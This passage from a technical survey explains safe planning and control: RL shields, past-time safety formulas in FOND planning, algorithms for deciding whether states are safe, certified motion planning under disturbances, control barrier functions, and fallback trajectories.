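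If a filter blocks only actions that put the goal out of reach, an agent with a "wait" action could wait forever, because each wait leaves the goal reachable. The filter could guarantee arrival by limiting the number of waits, but any limit can be raised. A filter that steps in after eleven waits interferes less than one that steps in after ten, so no filter that guarantees arrival is the most permissive. *Follow the STARs* (2025) likewise reports that minimal interference is harder to define for goals than for safety constraints, because no finite delay violates the requirement to reach the goal eventually.

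### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It may have to cause accidents before it learns to avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduces a shield that prevents this both during training and afterwards. The shield either gives the agent a list of permitted actions or replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses.

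One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

With 97 litres in the tank, a one-step filter would let the agent open the valve, because the level can reach at most 99 litres after one second. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, by which time the tank could have to hold 103 litres, more than it can hold. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres before the agent may reopen a closed valve.

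Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by treating the problem as a game in which the environment chooses the flows and the shield must keep the tank safe against every choice. The game has 602 states. The safe region is the game's winning region, the set of states from which the shield can always win.

The shield needs only a coarse model of the environment. The tank's model gives the range of each flow, but no probabilities and nothing about energy. It must be a complete action model, allowing everything the real tank can do. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct for every environment that fits the model. They also prove that it blocks actions only when necessary. For each blocked action, there is some environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which allowing the action would create a risk of violation that no later action could remove.

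The modelled environment may differ from the real one. If at least half a litre per second always flowed out of the real tank, the agent could safely open the valve at 94 litres, but the shield would still block that action. A shield that is maximally permissive for its model can therefore be overly conservative for the real tank.

A model that is too narrow is more harmful. The game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the shield, because no shield can be expected to handle events that its designers ruled out. If a burst pipe pours 5 litres per second into the tank, a rate outside the model, the shield enters a state counted as won and then permits every action.

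Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the video game Seaquest. They report computing times for all but Seaquest, and none exceeded two seconds. In the car test, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed. The shielded agents also learned faster in most of the tests. But these were simulations, and for the grid worlds the shield had an exact model, so the results do not show how well a shield works when its model is wrong.

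A shield can also affect what the agent learns. In one grid world, a robot had to avoid another moving agent. The only version of the robot that found the best path submitted its top three actions in ranked order, so that the shield could pick the first safe one, and received no penalty for the actions the shield rejected. An agent may also keep proposing unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay in place.

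Some environments have no safe region. If a robot can slip on any tile and slide any distance, every state carries some risk of failure, and a strict filter would block every action. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead lets users set a risk threshold, which limits the probability of failure but does not rule it out. In a test with slippery ground beside lava, the threshold determined how far from the lava the shield kept the agent.

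### Safety rules about the past

The tank's valve rule depends on the previous seconds as well as the present state. Such rules make the safe region larger and harder to compute, because the filter must distinguish between histories. Cano and colleagues study limits on speed, acceleration and higher derivatives of position. A car one metre from a wall is safe if parked but not if moving fast, so position alone does not determine whether it is safe.

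Acceleration depends on three successive positions. Cano and colleagues show that the shield needs to store only two, because it can try each possible next position as the third. In general, a limit on the k-th derivative requires the last k positions, and they prove that fewer are not always enough. On a road divided into 100 positions, this gives 10,000 combinations for acceleration and a million for the next derivative, jerk. To save work, they solve the speed-limit problem first and drop every history that breaks the limit before turning to acceleration.

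Other rules about the past need much less memory. Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Shielded FOND* (2024), add them to planning with nondeterministic actions and full observation, which researchers abbreviate as FOND. The planner looks for a strong or strong cyclic policy, and a logical formula about the past, the shield, must be true at every step. The formulas can use four operators:

- Yφ ("yesterday") means that φ was true one step ago.
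- φ S ψ ("since") means that ψ was true at some point and φ has been true ever since.
- Oφ ("once") means that φ is true now or was true at some earlier point.
- Hφ ("historically") means that φ has been true at every point so far.

These formulas can express every safety rule that linear temporal logic, the usual language for such requirements, can express about finite runs. For example, the rule that the hospital robot must disinfect its wheels on a mat before it enters the ward becomes

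ward → O mat.

The planner does not have to remember the robot's whole path to check this, because

O mat is equivalent to mat ∨ Y(O mat).

The robot has been on the mat if it is there now or was there at or before the previous step, so the planner needs only one extra fact, "Y(O mat)". This fact is false at the start, and after each action the planner sets it to the value that "O mat" had before the action. The same method works for "since" and "historically", so the number of extra facts grows only with the length of the formula.

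Fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning has lower worst-case complexity when goals are written as formulas about the past rather than the future. Bonassi and colleagues report that it is EXPTIME-complete with past formulas, the same as standard FOND planning, and 2EXPTIME-complete with future formulas.

They compare three ways of turning such a problem into an ordinary FOND problem. Let φ be the shield formula.

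- The *goal encoding* adds Hφ to the goal. No action is blocked, so the planner can go on exploring after a violation, although it can no longer reach the goal.
- The *detection encoding* makes φ a precondition of every action and part of the goal. A path can still enter a state that breaks the rule, but it ends there.
- The *regression encoding* works out, for each outcome of each action, what must be true beforehand for φ to be true afterwards, and makes this a precondition. No path can enter a state that breaks the rule.

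Suppose the robot has a "move to the ward" action. The detection encoding lets the planner add this move to a path that never touched the mat, but no further action is possible afterwards. The regression encoding blocks the move on such a path by giving it the precondition "O mat".

Bonassi and colleagues prove that each encoded problem has a solution exactly when the original problem does, so a correct and complete FOND planner remains correct and complete. For the detection encoding, the history fixes the value of every extra fact, so each run of the original problem matches exactly one run of the encoded problem. If a policy obeys the shield, φ is true whenever the policy acts, so the new precondition never blocks an action. Conversely, a policy for the encoded problem acts only where φ is true, and φ is true in the final state because it is part of the goal, so the policy obeys the shield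 throughout.

The encodings were tested on 56 problems about cleaning rooms, unstacking blocks and delivering coffee. The shields included requirements to keep the battery above its lowest level, finish a room before leaving it, and charge fully at least once every four steps. The planner, myND, searched for strong cyclic policies with a limit of 15 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. The last two columns give averages for the cleaning problems with the battery shield.

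| Encoding | Problems solved (of 56) | States expanded | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 31 | 3,407 | 101 |
| Detection | 52 | 746 | 24 |
| Regression | 47 | 560 | 106 |

Regression led to the smallest search but not the fastest. It added as many as 17,332 auxiliary rules to a problem, compared with an average of 41 for detection, and myND had to evaluate them in each state. All the results come from this one planner, and regression might do better with one that evaluates such rules more quickly.

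Regression is a one-step test, like the filter that let the robot drive onto the wet ramp. Checking only one step is harmless here because the planner examines the whole policy. It would try "right", find that a sliding robot has no permitted action, and discard "right" as well. Bonassi and colleagues note that an agent that acts while it plans needs regression, since it cannot undo a violation. Such an agent also needs to know the safe region, or regression will permit it to enter a trap.

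### Deciding whether a single state is safe

The safe region can also help find mistakes in a policy an agent has already learned. Jain and colleagues proposed in 2025 to search such a policy for *faults*, which are actions that can take the agent from a state inside the safe region to one outside it. An agent that drives down the wet ramp commits a fault, because it could have turned left. Braking in s₃ is not a fault, because by then no action could prevent the fall.

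To find faults, a program must decide whether particular states are safe. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) compares three algorithms for this. The first, Prop-U, computes the unsafe region by working backwards from the failures. It marks every action that may lead to an unsafe state, and a state is also unsafe once all its actions are marked. In the ramp example, it starts with the fall and marks "brake", which makes s₃ unsafe. It then marks "right", but s₀ still has "left" and remains safe. Prop-U handles each transition only once, so its running time is proportional to the number of transitions. Computing the safe region round by round can be much slower, because each round may examine every transition again.

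TarjanSafe, introduced by Jain and colleagues, searches for a safe policy from a given state. It picks an action, follows each of its outcomes, and backs up to try another action if any outcome is unsafe. When it reaches a state already on its current path, it has found a loop and stops exploring that branch. If its first choices are good, it visits only the states that a small safe policy can reach, which may be a tiny part of the state space.

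Loops can also make TarjanSafe extremely slow. Schmalz and Jain describe a problem with d layers of two states each, between a first and a last state. Every state has one action. From the first state and from each layer, this action may lead to either state of the next layer, and the last state leads back to the first. No failure is possible, so every state is safe. But all the states lie on loops through the first one, and TarjanSafe cannot record any of them as safe until it has finished with the first. It therefore explores a state again each time it arrives by a different path. There are 2ᵈ paths and only 2d + 2 states, so with 30 layers it follows more than a billion paths through 62 states. (The paper's theorem gives a lower bound of 2 to the power of the number of actions. The example has 2d + 2 actions, so it proves roughly the square root of that, which is still exponential.)

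Their new algorithm, iPI, uses *policy iteration*. It starts with any policy and checks the states that the policy can reach, visiting each only once per pass. If all of a state's actions may lead to states known to be unsafe, iPI records that state as unsafe. It then changes the policy to avoid the unsafe states and checks again. iPI stops when a policy reaches no unsafe state, or when the state in question proves unsafe. If the initial policy chooses "right" at the ramp, the first pass finds that s₃ is unsafe, and the second confirms that "left" is safe.

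Every pass before the last adds at least one state to the unsafe set, so the number of passes cannot exceed the number of states. In the table, n is the number of states and t is the number of transitions.

| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | Proportional to the number of failure states | Proportional to t |
| TarjanSafe | Proportional to the size of the smallest safe policy | Exponential in n |
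| iPI | Proportional to the size of the smallest safe policy | Proportional to n × t |

Each run in the experiments had 15 minutes and 12 GB of memory. The iPI algorithm decided almost all states within one second, and TarjanSafe was about as fast across all domains combined. Schmalz and Jain then added a domain that resembles the layered example. It is based on the game Flappy Bird, and in it a bird flies round a track for ever and must avoid obstacles. On the safe states in this domain, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's. On the unsafe states there was no significant difference, because both algorithms could prove that a state was unsafe without following every path.

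### Linear in the states, exponential in the description

Prop-U has the best worst case of the three, with time linear in the number of transitions, but Schmalz and Jain could not use it in their experiments because it ran out of memory. A short problem description can define an enormous number of states and transitions. The largest problems in the experiments have 80 whole-number variables with values up to 70, which allows more than 10¹⁴⁷ combinations. Prop-U begins by listing the failure states, and there were already too many to store. Schmalz and Jain also tried binary decision diagrams, which can store some very large sets compactly. The diagrams held the failure states but grew too large after a few backward steps.

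Any algorithm that decides whether a state is safe must, in the worst case, take time exponential in the length of the problem description. If a FOND problem with n yes-or-no facts has a strong policy, it has one that reaches the goal in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. We can therefore add a step counter, which takes only n more facts, and count it as a failure if the steps run out before the agent reaches the goal. An agent that avoids this failure must reach the goal, so a safe policy for the new problem is a strong policy for the original. Deciding whether a state is safe is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a strong policy exists, which is EXPTIME-complete.

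TarjanSafe and iPI succeeded on the large problems because they only had to determine whether one state was safe. This required finding just one safe policy or one proof that none exists, which was usually easy in these benchmarks. A filter could work the same way by checking the possible outcomes of each action when the agent proposes it, instead of computing the safe region in advance. It would still be maximally permissive, but it might sometimes take longer than the agent can wait.

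### Moving between safe states

Some planners reduce computation by giving up maximal permissiveness. *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) considers agents whose own actions are reliable but whose surroundings change. In one of its domains, an underwater vehicle collects samples while ships pass through the area, and a ship that moves into the vehicle's cell destroys it. Any combination of compatible events may occur after each action, so ten independent events can produce up to 1,024 outcomes per action. Finding strong and strong cyclic policies therefore takes a great deal of computation.

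Chrpa and colleagues call a state safe if no sequence of events alone can turn it into a *dead end*, a state from which the goal is out of reach. An agent in a safe state can wait there indefinitely. This condition is stricter than belonging to the safe region. The state of a vehicle in a shipping lane can belong to the safe region if the vehicle can get out in time, but it is not safe in this sense because the vehicle has to move.

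The agent crosses unsafe states only with a *robust plan*, a fixed sequence of actions that works whatever events occur in the meantime, much like a conformant plan. To find one, the planner tracks which facts events may have made true and which they may have made false. It uses an action only if events cannot have made any of its preconditions false. The plans it finds are correct, but it can miss others because it treats each fact separately. For example, if a ship may be in either of two cells, the planner also prepares for events that would require the ship to be in both.

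The method works as follows:

1. Look for a robust plan all the way to the goal, and carry it out if there is one.
2. Otherwise, find an ordinary plan that ignores events but takes as few unsafe actions in a row as possible.
3. Carry out the longest opening part of this plan that is robust and ends in a safe state.
4. If no such part exists, look for a robust plan to the next safe state on the route. If that fails too, wait for one step.
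5. Observe the new state and continue from step 3 with the rest of the plan.

In one example, the vehicle's route crosses a ship's path twice. The vehicle needs five steps to get across the first time, and the ship needs eight to reach that point, so this part of the plan is robust. At the second crossing, the ship could arrive before the vehicle gets across. The vehicle therefore stops in a safe state before that crossing, observes where the ship is, and finds a robust plan that passes behind the ship.

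If the agent starts in a safe state, it returns to one after every round, so it never enters a dead end. Chrpa and colleagues ran the method 100 times on each of 12 problems. Six involved the underwater vehicle, and in the other six an agent had to cross platforms that shrink and vanish. They compared the method with two that only replan, and with an earlier method of their own that retreats when a state looks dangerous.

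| Method | Successful runs, by problem | Average planning time, by problem |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action is impossible | 1–98% | 0.2–1.3 s |
| Replan after every event | 0–93% | 2.7–43.6 s |
| Retreat from dangerous states | 80–100% | 1.4–21.5 s |
| Move between safe states | 100% | 0.4–7.0 s |

They also gave the problems to PRP, a FOND planner that looks for strong cyclic policies. It solved only the easiest underwater problem, in 987 seconds, and ran out of time on the other 11 after 30 minutes each. The new method needed 0.4 seconds of planning for the problem PRP solved.

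The method does not guarantee that the agent reaches the goal, even when a strong cyclic policy would. Suppose the agent has to cross three shrinking platforms in a row. A large platform can vanish in three steps, so the third may disappear while the agent is on it, and no robust plan exists. An agent following a strong cyclic policy would step onto the first platform, check the other two, and go on only if they were still large enough, or step back if the first began to shrink. The method does not look for such branching plans, so its agent waits on solid ground forever. The agent never reports failure, so an observer cannot tell whether it is waiting for a better moment or is permanently stuck.

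Chrpa and colleagues also require an expert to describe in advance which states are safe. The description may leave out some safe states, which only makes the agent more cautious. But if it wrongly includes a cell that a ship can enter, the vehicle may stop there to wait.

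## Robot motion planning with certified safety

The planners described so far search finitely many states. A real robot can stand anywhere on the floor and face in any direction, so it has infinitely many. Forward search cannot try them all, and a path may never return to exactly the same state. *Motion planning* is the problem of moving a robot through such a continuous space without hitting anything.

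### Giving up exact completeness

A planner can be complete by dividing the free space into finitely many regions and searching them. This works well for a small robot on a flat floor with straight walls. For a robot arm it takes much more computation, because each joint adds a dimension to the space, where even a table edge has a complicated curved shape. John Reif proved in 1979 that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, and the exact algorithm that John Canny published in the 1980s takes time exponential in the number of joints.

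Planning on a grid is simpler than exact planning but takes no less computation. With 100 positions for each of six joints, the grid has 10¹² cells. Unlike an exact planner, a grid planner that finds no path has not proved that none exists, because the grid may be too coarse to show one.

Many planners therefore pick states at random. The best known is RRT (rapidly exploring random tree), which Steven LaValle introduced in 1998. Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, describe the loop that such planners share:

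1. Pick a random state.
2. Select a state that is already in the tree, such as the nearest one.
3. Extend the tree from there by applying a control for a short time.
4. Check whether the new state is valid, and discard it if not.
5. Add it to the tree, and return the path if it has reached the goal.

RRT is *probabilistically complete*: if a path exists with some clearance from obstacles, the chance of finding it tends to 1 as the number of samples grows. How fast this happens depends on the narrowest passage. Suppose a robot 0.9 m wide must cross a 20 m by 20 m floor through a passage 2 m long. If the passage is 1 m wide, the robot's centre must stay in a strip 0.1 m wide, which is 1/2,000 of the floor. If the planner needs one random point in that strip, the chance that it still has none after 10,000 samples is about 0.7%. If the passage is 0.91 m wide, that chance is 61%.

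A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) cannot prove that no path exists, because when there is none it keeps sampling until someone stops it. If 10,000 samples have not produced a path, the user cannot tell whether the floor is blocked or the samples missed a narrow passage.

### A corridor that looks too narrow

The validity check in step 4 can also make a planner miss paths. Suppose the hospital robot is 0.6 m wide and its position may be off by up to 0.15 m on either side. The planner requires 0.9 m of free width, so it rejects a 0.8 m gap. The robot might well get through, because it hits a wall only if it is off by more than 0.1 m. But the planner cannot prove that the error will stay within that limit, and more samples will not change the result of the check.

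If engineers fit a better position sensor and can show that the error never exceeds 0.09 m, the robot needs only 0.78 m and the planner accepts the gap. Engineers can also estimate how likely large errors are and accept a small risk of collision. Gracia and colleagues take this approach for robots that face disturbances, such as wind, whose probability distribution is unknown.

One paper's planner works from records of earlier runs. The probability that the robot is clear of obstacles at each step must exceed a threshold p, and so must the probability that it ends in the goal region. Because the records may be unrepresentative, these guarantees hold with confidence 1 − β. A feedback controller steers the robot back towards the planned path. In the linear systems the paper covers, the remaining error behaves the same way whichever path the robot follows, so the planner can learn the errors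 once and apply them to every path it considers.

The recorded errors may be unrepresentative, so the planner considers every distribution within a *Wasserstein distance* ε of the recorded one, where ε is large enough to include the true distribution with the required confidence. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The checker takes the recorded errors that come closest to an obstacle and moves them into it until the average movement reaches ε. If the probability remaining outside the obstacle exceeds p, the state is valid.

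For the 0.8 m gap, suppose no recorded error exceeds 0.05 m. Each error would then have to grow by at least another 0.05 m before the robot touched a wall. Moving 1% of the probability that far requires an average shift of at least 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 m. If ε is less than 0.0005 m, the checker can certify that the risk is below 1%, and the planner accepts the gap.

Reaching such a small ε takes many records. For a single quantity, such as the sideways error, a standard estimate together with the paper's confidence term gives

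ε = (φ / √N) · (1/2 + √(ln(1/β) / 2)),

where N is the number of records and φ is the width of the range in which the error must lie. The error is at most 0.15 m on either side, so φ is 0.3 m. With β = 0.001, the robot needs about two million records.

Halving ε takes four times as many records in this two-dimensional case, but about 256 times as many for a state with eight dimensions. (Gracia and colleagues give the relation as ε ∝ N⁻ⁿ for n dimensions, which would mean that higher dimensions need fewer records. The standard exponent is −1/n.) To reduce the number of records needed, they learn only the errors that matter for a constraint. To avoid walls, for example, the planner needs only the robot's two position coordinates.

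The recovered path has a weaker safety guarantee. The 0.9 m rule excluded every collision as long as the error bound was correct, but the new check allows a 1% collision risk at each step. Over 50 steps, these risks could add up to as much as 50%.

### Complete relative to the checker

Gracia and colleagues prove that every plan their planner returns meets the constraints with the stated confidence. The guarantee holds because the checker accepts a plan only if it passes under the worst distribution in a set that includes the true one. The theorem assumes that the robot's dynamics are linear and known, and that disturbances at different steps are independent and stay within a known range. A gust of wind lasting several steps would violate the independence assumption.

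The completeness theorem covers only plans that the checker accepts. If such a plan exists, the chance of finding one tends to 1 as the number of iterations grows. The proof relies on the worst-case probability changing continuously with the plan. If a plan's worst-case probability exceeds the threshold, those of nearby plans therefore do too, and random sampling eventually finds one of these plans.

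Strictly, the theorem requires the plan to be valid for one fixed set of distributions that contains those of all time steps, although ε may differ between steps. The planner may find plans that fail this stricter condition, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

The paper compares two checks. The exact check moves probability as described above. The quick check uses a precomputed ball that contains the error with probability above p, and accepts a state if the ball, centred on the planned position, touches no obstacle. An adaptive version runs the quick check first. If that fails, it measures how much of the ball overlaps with obstacles, then runs the exact check with a probability that depends on how often that check has succeeded for similar overlaps. Because this probability is always above zero, the adaptive version keeps the completeness guarantee.

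Gracia and colleagues ran each planner 100 times per map, with a limit of 300 seconds. The table shows how often each planner found a path through passages of different widths, and its average time when it did. The disturbances were Gaussian, but this information was not available to the planners. The "mean and spread" planner is an earlier method that uses only those two properties of the errors.

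| Width | Mean and spread | Quick check | Exact check | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100%, 0.05 s | 100%, 0.03 s | 89%, 142 s | 100%, 5 s |
| 0.5 | 100%, 0.42 s | 100%, 0.10 s | 86%, 136 s | 100%, 13 s |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100%, 0.28 s | 82%, 155 s | 100%, 24 s |
| 0.18 | 0% | 0% | 81%, 136 s | 97%, 84 s |

At a width of 0.3, the adaptive planner took almost 90 times as long as the quick planner to solve the same problem. At 0.18, only the planners with access to the exact check reached the goal. After 60 seconds on that map, the quick planner had built a tree of 579,358 states without reaching the goal, while the adaptive planner had found a path with a tree of 30,063 states.

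The adaptive version was not always the best. With non-Gaussian disturbances and a width of 0.3, it succeeded in 33% of runs, compared with 71% for the exact check alone. On maps with ten random obstacles, it found a path in 81% of runs under Gaussian disturbances. Some of the failed runs may have been on maps with no path, but a timeout does not show whether a path exists.

When Gracia and colleagues simulated the plans, 99–100% of the runs succeeded. They define p as the minimum probability of safety but give it as 0.01 in these tests, so they presumably mean a permitted risk of 1%. The planners had 100 million recorded runs to learn from. Recording that many is easy in a simulator, but it would take about 32 years with a real robot that needed ten seconds per run.

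A second test used a simulated drone with eight state variables and a limit on its control effort. The adaptive planner found a path in every run on three maps, in 4 to 10 seconds on average, and all the simulated flights succeeded. The proof for this case needs a correction. With two constraints, the printed quick check requires each ball to contain the error with probability above p/2. For p = 0.99 that is 49.5%, which is far too weak. Each ball should get half of the permitted risk, so it should contain the error with probability above 99.5%.

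### A guarantee in finite time

A planner can avoid sampling if the obstacles have flat sides. Rose, Jewison and How (2026) point out in *PRISM* that sampling planners cannot guarantee completeness for any fixed amount of computing time. Their planner, PRISM, enlarges the obstacles by an error margin and divides the remaining space exactly into overlapping convex regions. There are finitely many regions, so the planner can build a complete map of how they connect.

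PRISM assumes Gaussian disturbances with a known spread. For a permitted risk of 1% at a wall, the margin is 2.33 standard deviations of the robot's position. If the hospital robot's position has a standard deviation of 6.4 cm, the margin is 15 cm, which makes the 0.8 m gap too narrow. PRISM can have the robot hold its position at the start while feedback control reduces the uncertainty. If this lowers the standard deviation to 4 cm and keeps it there, the robot needs 0.79 m and can use the gap.

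The completeness theorem assumes that every passage is wider than the margin requires. It also assumes that the robot is at rest at the start and the goal, that its initial uncertainty is not too large, and that the goal does not require too much precision. In simulation, PRISM's map covered every case in the easy and medium scenarios. In the hardest scenario, which violates the theorem's assumptions, it covered 97–100% of cases, while the other methods covered less than 45%.

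### Certifying space that the robot has not yet seen

These planners work from known obstacle positions, which a drone in an unfamiliar building lacks. A drone with a forward-facing camera also cannot see the space above it before it climbs through a hole in the ceiling. *SCOPE* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that allows such a drone to enter a space only after the drone has observed all of it and found it empty.

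SCOPE divides the building into small cubes, each free, occupied or unknown. The *certified graph* contains every position where a safety box around the drone would lie entirely in free cubes. The *optimistic graph* contains every position where the box would touch no known obstacle. These graphs correspond to Aineto and Scala's sound and complete models, respectively. A route in the certified graph is safe if the map is right, and a route that the optimistic graph excludes is certainly blocked.

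The planner works as follows:

1. Find a route to the goal in the optimistic graph.
2. Follow the route to the first position that is not in the certified graph.
3. Look for a viewpoint from which the drone can see the unknown cubes around that position.
4. Fly there through the certified graph, update the map and plan again.
5. If the drone can reach useful viewpoints only through uncertified space, make one of them a temporary goal and apply the same steps to it.

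Yuan and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches the goal under three assumptions:

- Some finite sequence of certified flights and observations leads to the goal, using only the kinds of viewpoint and connection that SCOPE generates.
- The sensor makes no mistakes, so cubes change from unknown to free or occupied and never change back.
- The search has unlimited time.

Every map update settles at least one unknown cube, so the number of updates cannot exceed the number of cubes. Between updates the map is fixed, and the search has finitely many options. SCOPE also records the viewpoints it has ruled out, and the proof shows that it never rules out one that the drone needs.

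If the search runs out of time, SCOPE records an "incomplete planning tick" and does not rule out the viewpoint it was examining. It reports failure only after trying every option, so a reported failure proves that no sequence of the required kind exists for the current map. Users can therefore tell an unfinished search from a problem with no solution, which they cannot do with an RRT.

The safety guarantee is a separate result that does not require unlimited time or a route to the goal. If the drone's trajectory stays within the certified region, the drone's whole safety box is in known free space at every moment. This protects the drone only if the map is correct and the obstacles do not move. The search returns routes that stay within the region, but the drone flies a smoothed version, which may cut a corner and leave it. The guarantee therefore covers the smoothed trajectory only if a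 further check confirms that it stays inside. Without that check, Yuan and colleagues call the smoothed trajectory "certification-guided rather than formally certified".

The paper compares SCOPE with the researchers' own versions of three earlier planners on 20 random tasks in each of five simulated scenes. The table totals the results. "Without risky entries" means the drone also never entered uncertified space, apart from grazing the edge of a cube.

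| Planner | Goals reached (of 100) | Reached without risky entries |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE, search only | 100 | 90 |
| SCOPE with smoothing | 100 | 85 |
| OmniPlanner-TR | 51 | 51 |
| CPA-search | 79 | 1 |
| FOV-FMT*-search | 51 | 11 |

OmniPlanner-TR stays in observed space but does not specifically seek the views that would open the route. It never reached the goal in the four-storey scene. CPA-search reached it in 11 of 20 attempts but entered an average of 525 risky cubes per attempt.

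Yuan and colleagues attribute the search-only version's ten imperfect runs to a simulator fault that made some cubes flicker between free and occupied. The drone kept at least 0.33 m of clearance in all ten. However, the tests measured safety against SCOPE's own certified graph, which favours a planner built around that graph. They also hardly used the temporary goals of step 5, which cause much of the difficulty in the completeness proof, because SCOPE needed them only 15 times in 200 runs.

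The cubes add further conservatism. The safety box is 1 m wide and each cube is 0.1 m wide, so the drone needs 11 free cubes side by side. SCOPE would reject a 1.05 m opening, even though the box fits. In the tests, the openings between rooms and floors were at least 1.5 m wide.

### Control barrier functions

A planned path does not by itself keep a robot safe, because a controller has to carry it out. Many robots use a *control barrier function* as a safety filter for their motor commands. Its designer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive or zero in the states to be kept and negative outside them. In each state x, the robot must have an available command u for which

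ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. At the boundary, h is 0 and may not decrease, so the robot cannot cross. From the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's command.

Some command then always keeps the robot inside the set of states where h is at least 0, so that set lies within the safe region. This holds only if a suitable command exists in every state of the set. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that published safety claims often assume this without checking. The resulting theorem amounts to "the system is safe if there is a controller that keeps it safe". In a deliberately extreme example, a robot at a wall and moving into it at the speed of light counts as "safe"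 under this assumption alone.

Kim identifies several assumptions that such claims tend to hide:

- The motors and brakes are strong enough to carry out the commands that the condition requires.
- The filter's optimisation problem has a solution at every future moment, not just now.
- The commands change smoothly enough for the mathematical theorem to apply.
- The robot in the experiments has the same kind of dynamics as the one in the theorem.

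The last assumption often fails because the experiments use robots that can stop instantly, and any such robot can avoid a fixed obstacle by standing still. In Kim's simulations with ten round obstacles, a robot of this kind never collided, even when its filter checked only that the next position was free. A robot with inertia collided in 87–93% of the trials when it used the corresponding simple filter.

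A barrier function helped the robot with inertia, but only when carefully tuned. The *gain* sets how steep α is, and a higher gain lets the robot approach obstacles faster. Kim tested five top speeds and ran 100 trials for each combination.

| Gain | Collisions per 100 trials, by top speed |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 at every speed |
| 3 | 0–33 |
| 4 | 17–68 |
| 5 | 50–82 |

Kim notes that collision-free results do not prove that the barrier is valid. Rewarding a learning agent for respecting the barrier does not prove this either. In a simulated crowd of 20 moving obstacles, such a reward reduced the share of runs with collisions from 19.4% to 15.6%. Adding the filter lowered it to 9.8%. Collisions still occurred because the constraints for several obstacles can conflict and the filter acts only at intervals.

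### How a badly tuned barrier hides a path

Some planners use a barrier condition as the validity check in an RRT and discard every state that violates it. Kim warns that if the barrier is too conservative or badly tuned, the planner may report "no solution" even though a collision-free path exists.

For example, suppose a robot driving towards a shelf has a top speed of 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². At top speed it needs v²/(2a) = 0.25 m to stop. The barrier rule limits its speed towards the shelf to γ times its distance from it, where γ is the gain. To keep to this limit, the robot has to brake at γ times its speed. At top speed, it can brake that hard only if γ is at most 2.

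| Gain γ | Smallest distance allowed at 1 m/s | Braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | 1 m/s² |
| 2 | 0.5 m | 2 m/s² |
| 5 | 0.2 m | 5 m/s² (impossible) |

Suppose the only route to the office takes the robot to within 0.4 m of the shelf at full speed before it turns. The route is safe because the robot could still stop in time, but with a gain of 1 or 2 the planner rejects it. With a gain of 5, the planner accepts the route but also accepts states 0.2 m from the shelf, where the robot can no longer stop. With a gain of 3, it accepts the route and rejects those states, but the robot would have to brake at 3 m/s² to stay within the limit at top speed, which it cannot do. The brakes can keep the robot within the limit at top speed only if the gain is at most 2, and with any such gain the planner rejects the route.

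The rule d ≥ v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the shelf, accepts the route and never requires braking harder than 2 m/s². It describes the safe region exactly, so a planner that uses it rejects no safe path. Such a formula is easy to find for a robot moving in a straight line. Kim mentions methods that can compute the safe region for other systems with few dimensions, but in higher dimensions designers often rely on guesses and tuning.

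### Fallback trajectories

A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds and almost 19 m to stop, so it cannot wait on the road for its planner to finish. It can stay safe without a complete planner if it always has a *fallback trajectory*, a verified manoeuvre that brings it to a stop where it can safely stay.

In each planning cycle, the planner looks for a trajectory for the next fraction of a second, together with a new fallback that starts where this trajectory ends. If it finds and verifies both in time, the car follows the new trajectory. Otherwise, the car carries out the fallback from the previous cycle. A car that begins a cycle with a verified fallback either gets a new one or uses the old one to stop, so a planning failure delays the trip without making the car unsafe.

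The same idea works for drones. Yuan and colleagues mention FASTER, an aerial planner that keeps a safe fallback while it plans through unknown space. Each SCOPE trajectory ends with the drone at rest, so the drone can hover there if no new plan arrives in time.

A car can also postpone a decision by planning for several outcomes, as in the contingent plans for the blood test. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a crossing 20 m ahead, where a pedestrian is standing. The car needs 10 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², so it can keep its speed for one more second while it tracks the pedestrian. A *contingency plan* consists of this shared first second and two branches, one that stops and one that drives on. If it is still unclear after that second what the pedestrian will do, the car takes the branch that stops. A planner that had to commit to a single trajectory at the outset would have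 to stop for every pedestrian at the kerb.

Both the safety guarantee and the planner's ability to find a trajectory depend on the model of other road users. If the model allows anyone on the pavement to step out at any moment, a car in a busy street can verify almost no trajectories except very slow ones. If the model assumes that people stay on the pavement, the planner easily finds trajectories and fallbacks, but they do not protect a child who runs into the road.

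## Language-model planners whose plans are checked by a separate program

An RRT picks states at random and relies on a separate check to discard the invalid ones. Similarly, a language model can propose whole plans for a separate program to check. Because the model learns from huge amounts of text, a user can describe a task in ordinary words and get back a list of actions. The model may draw on knowledge that nobody wrote into an action model, such as where people usually keep knives. But some of its actions may be impossible or dangerous, and nobody can prove in advance that they won't be.

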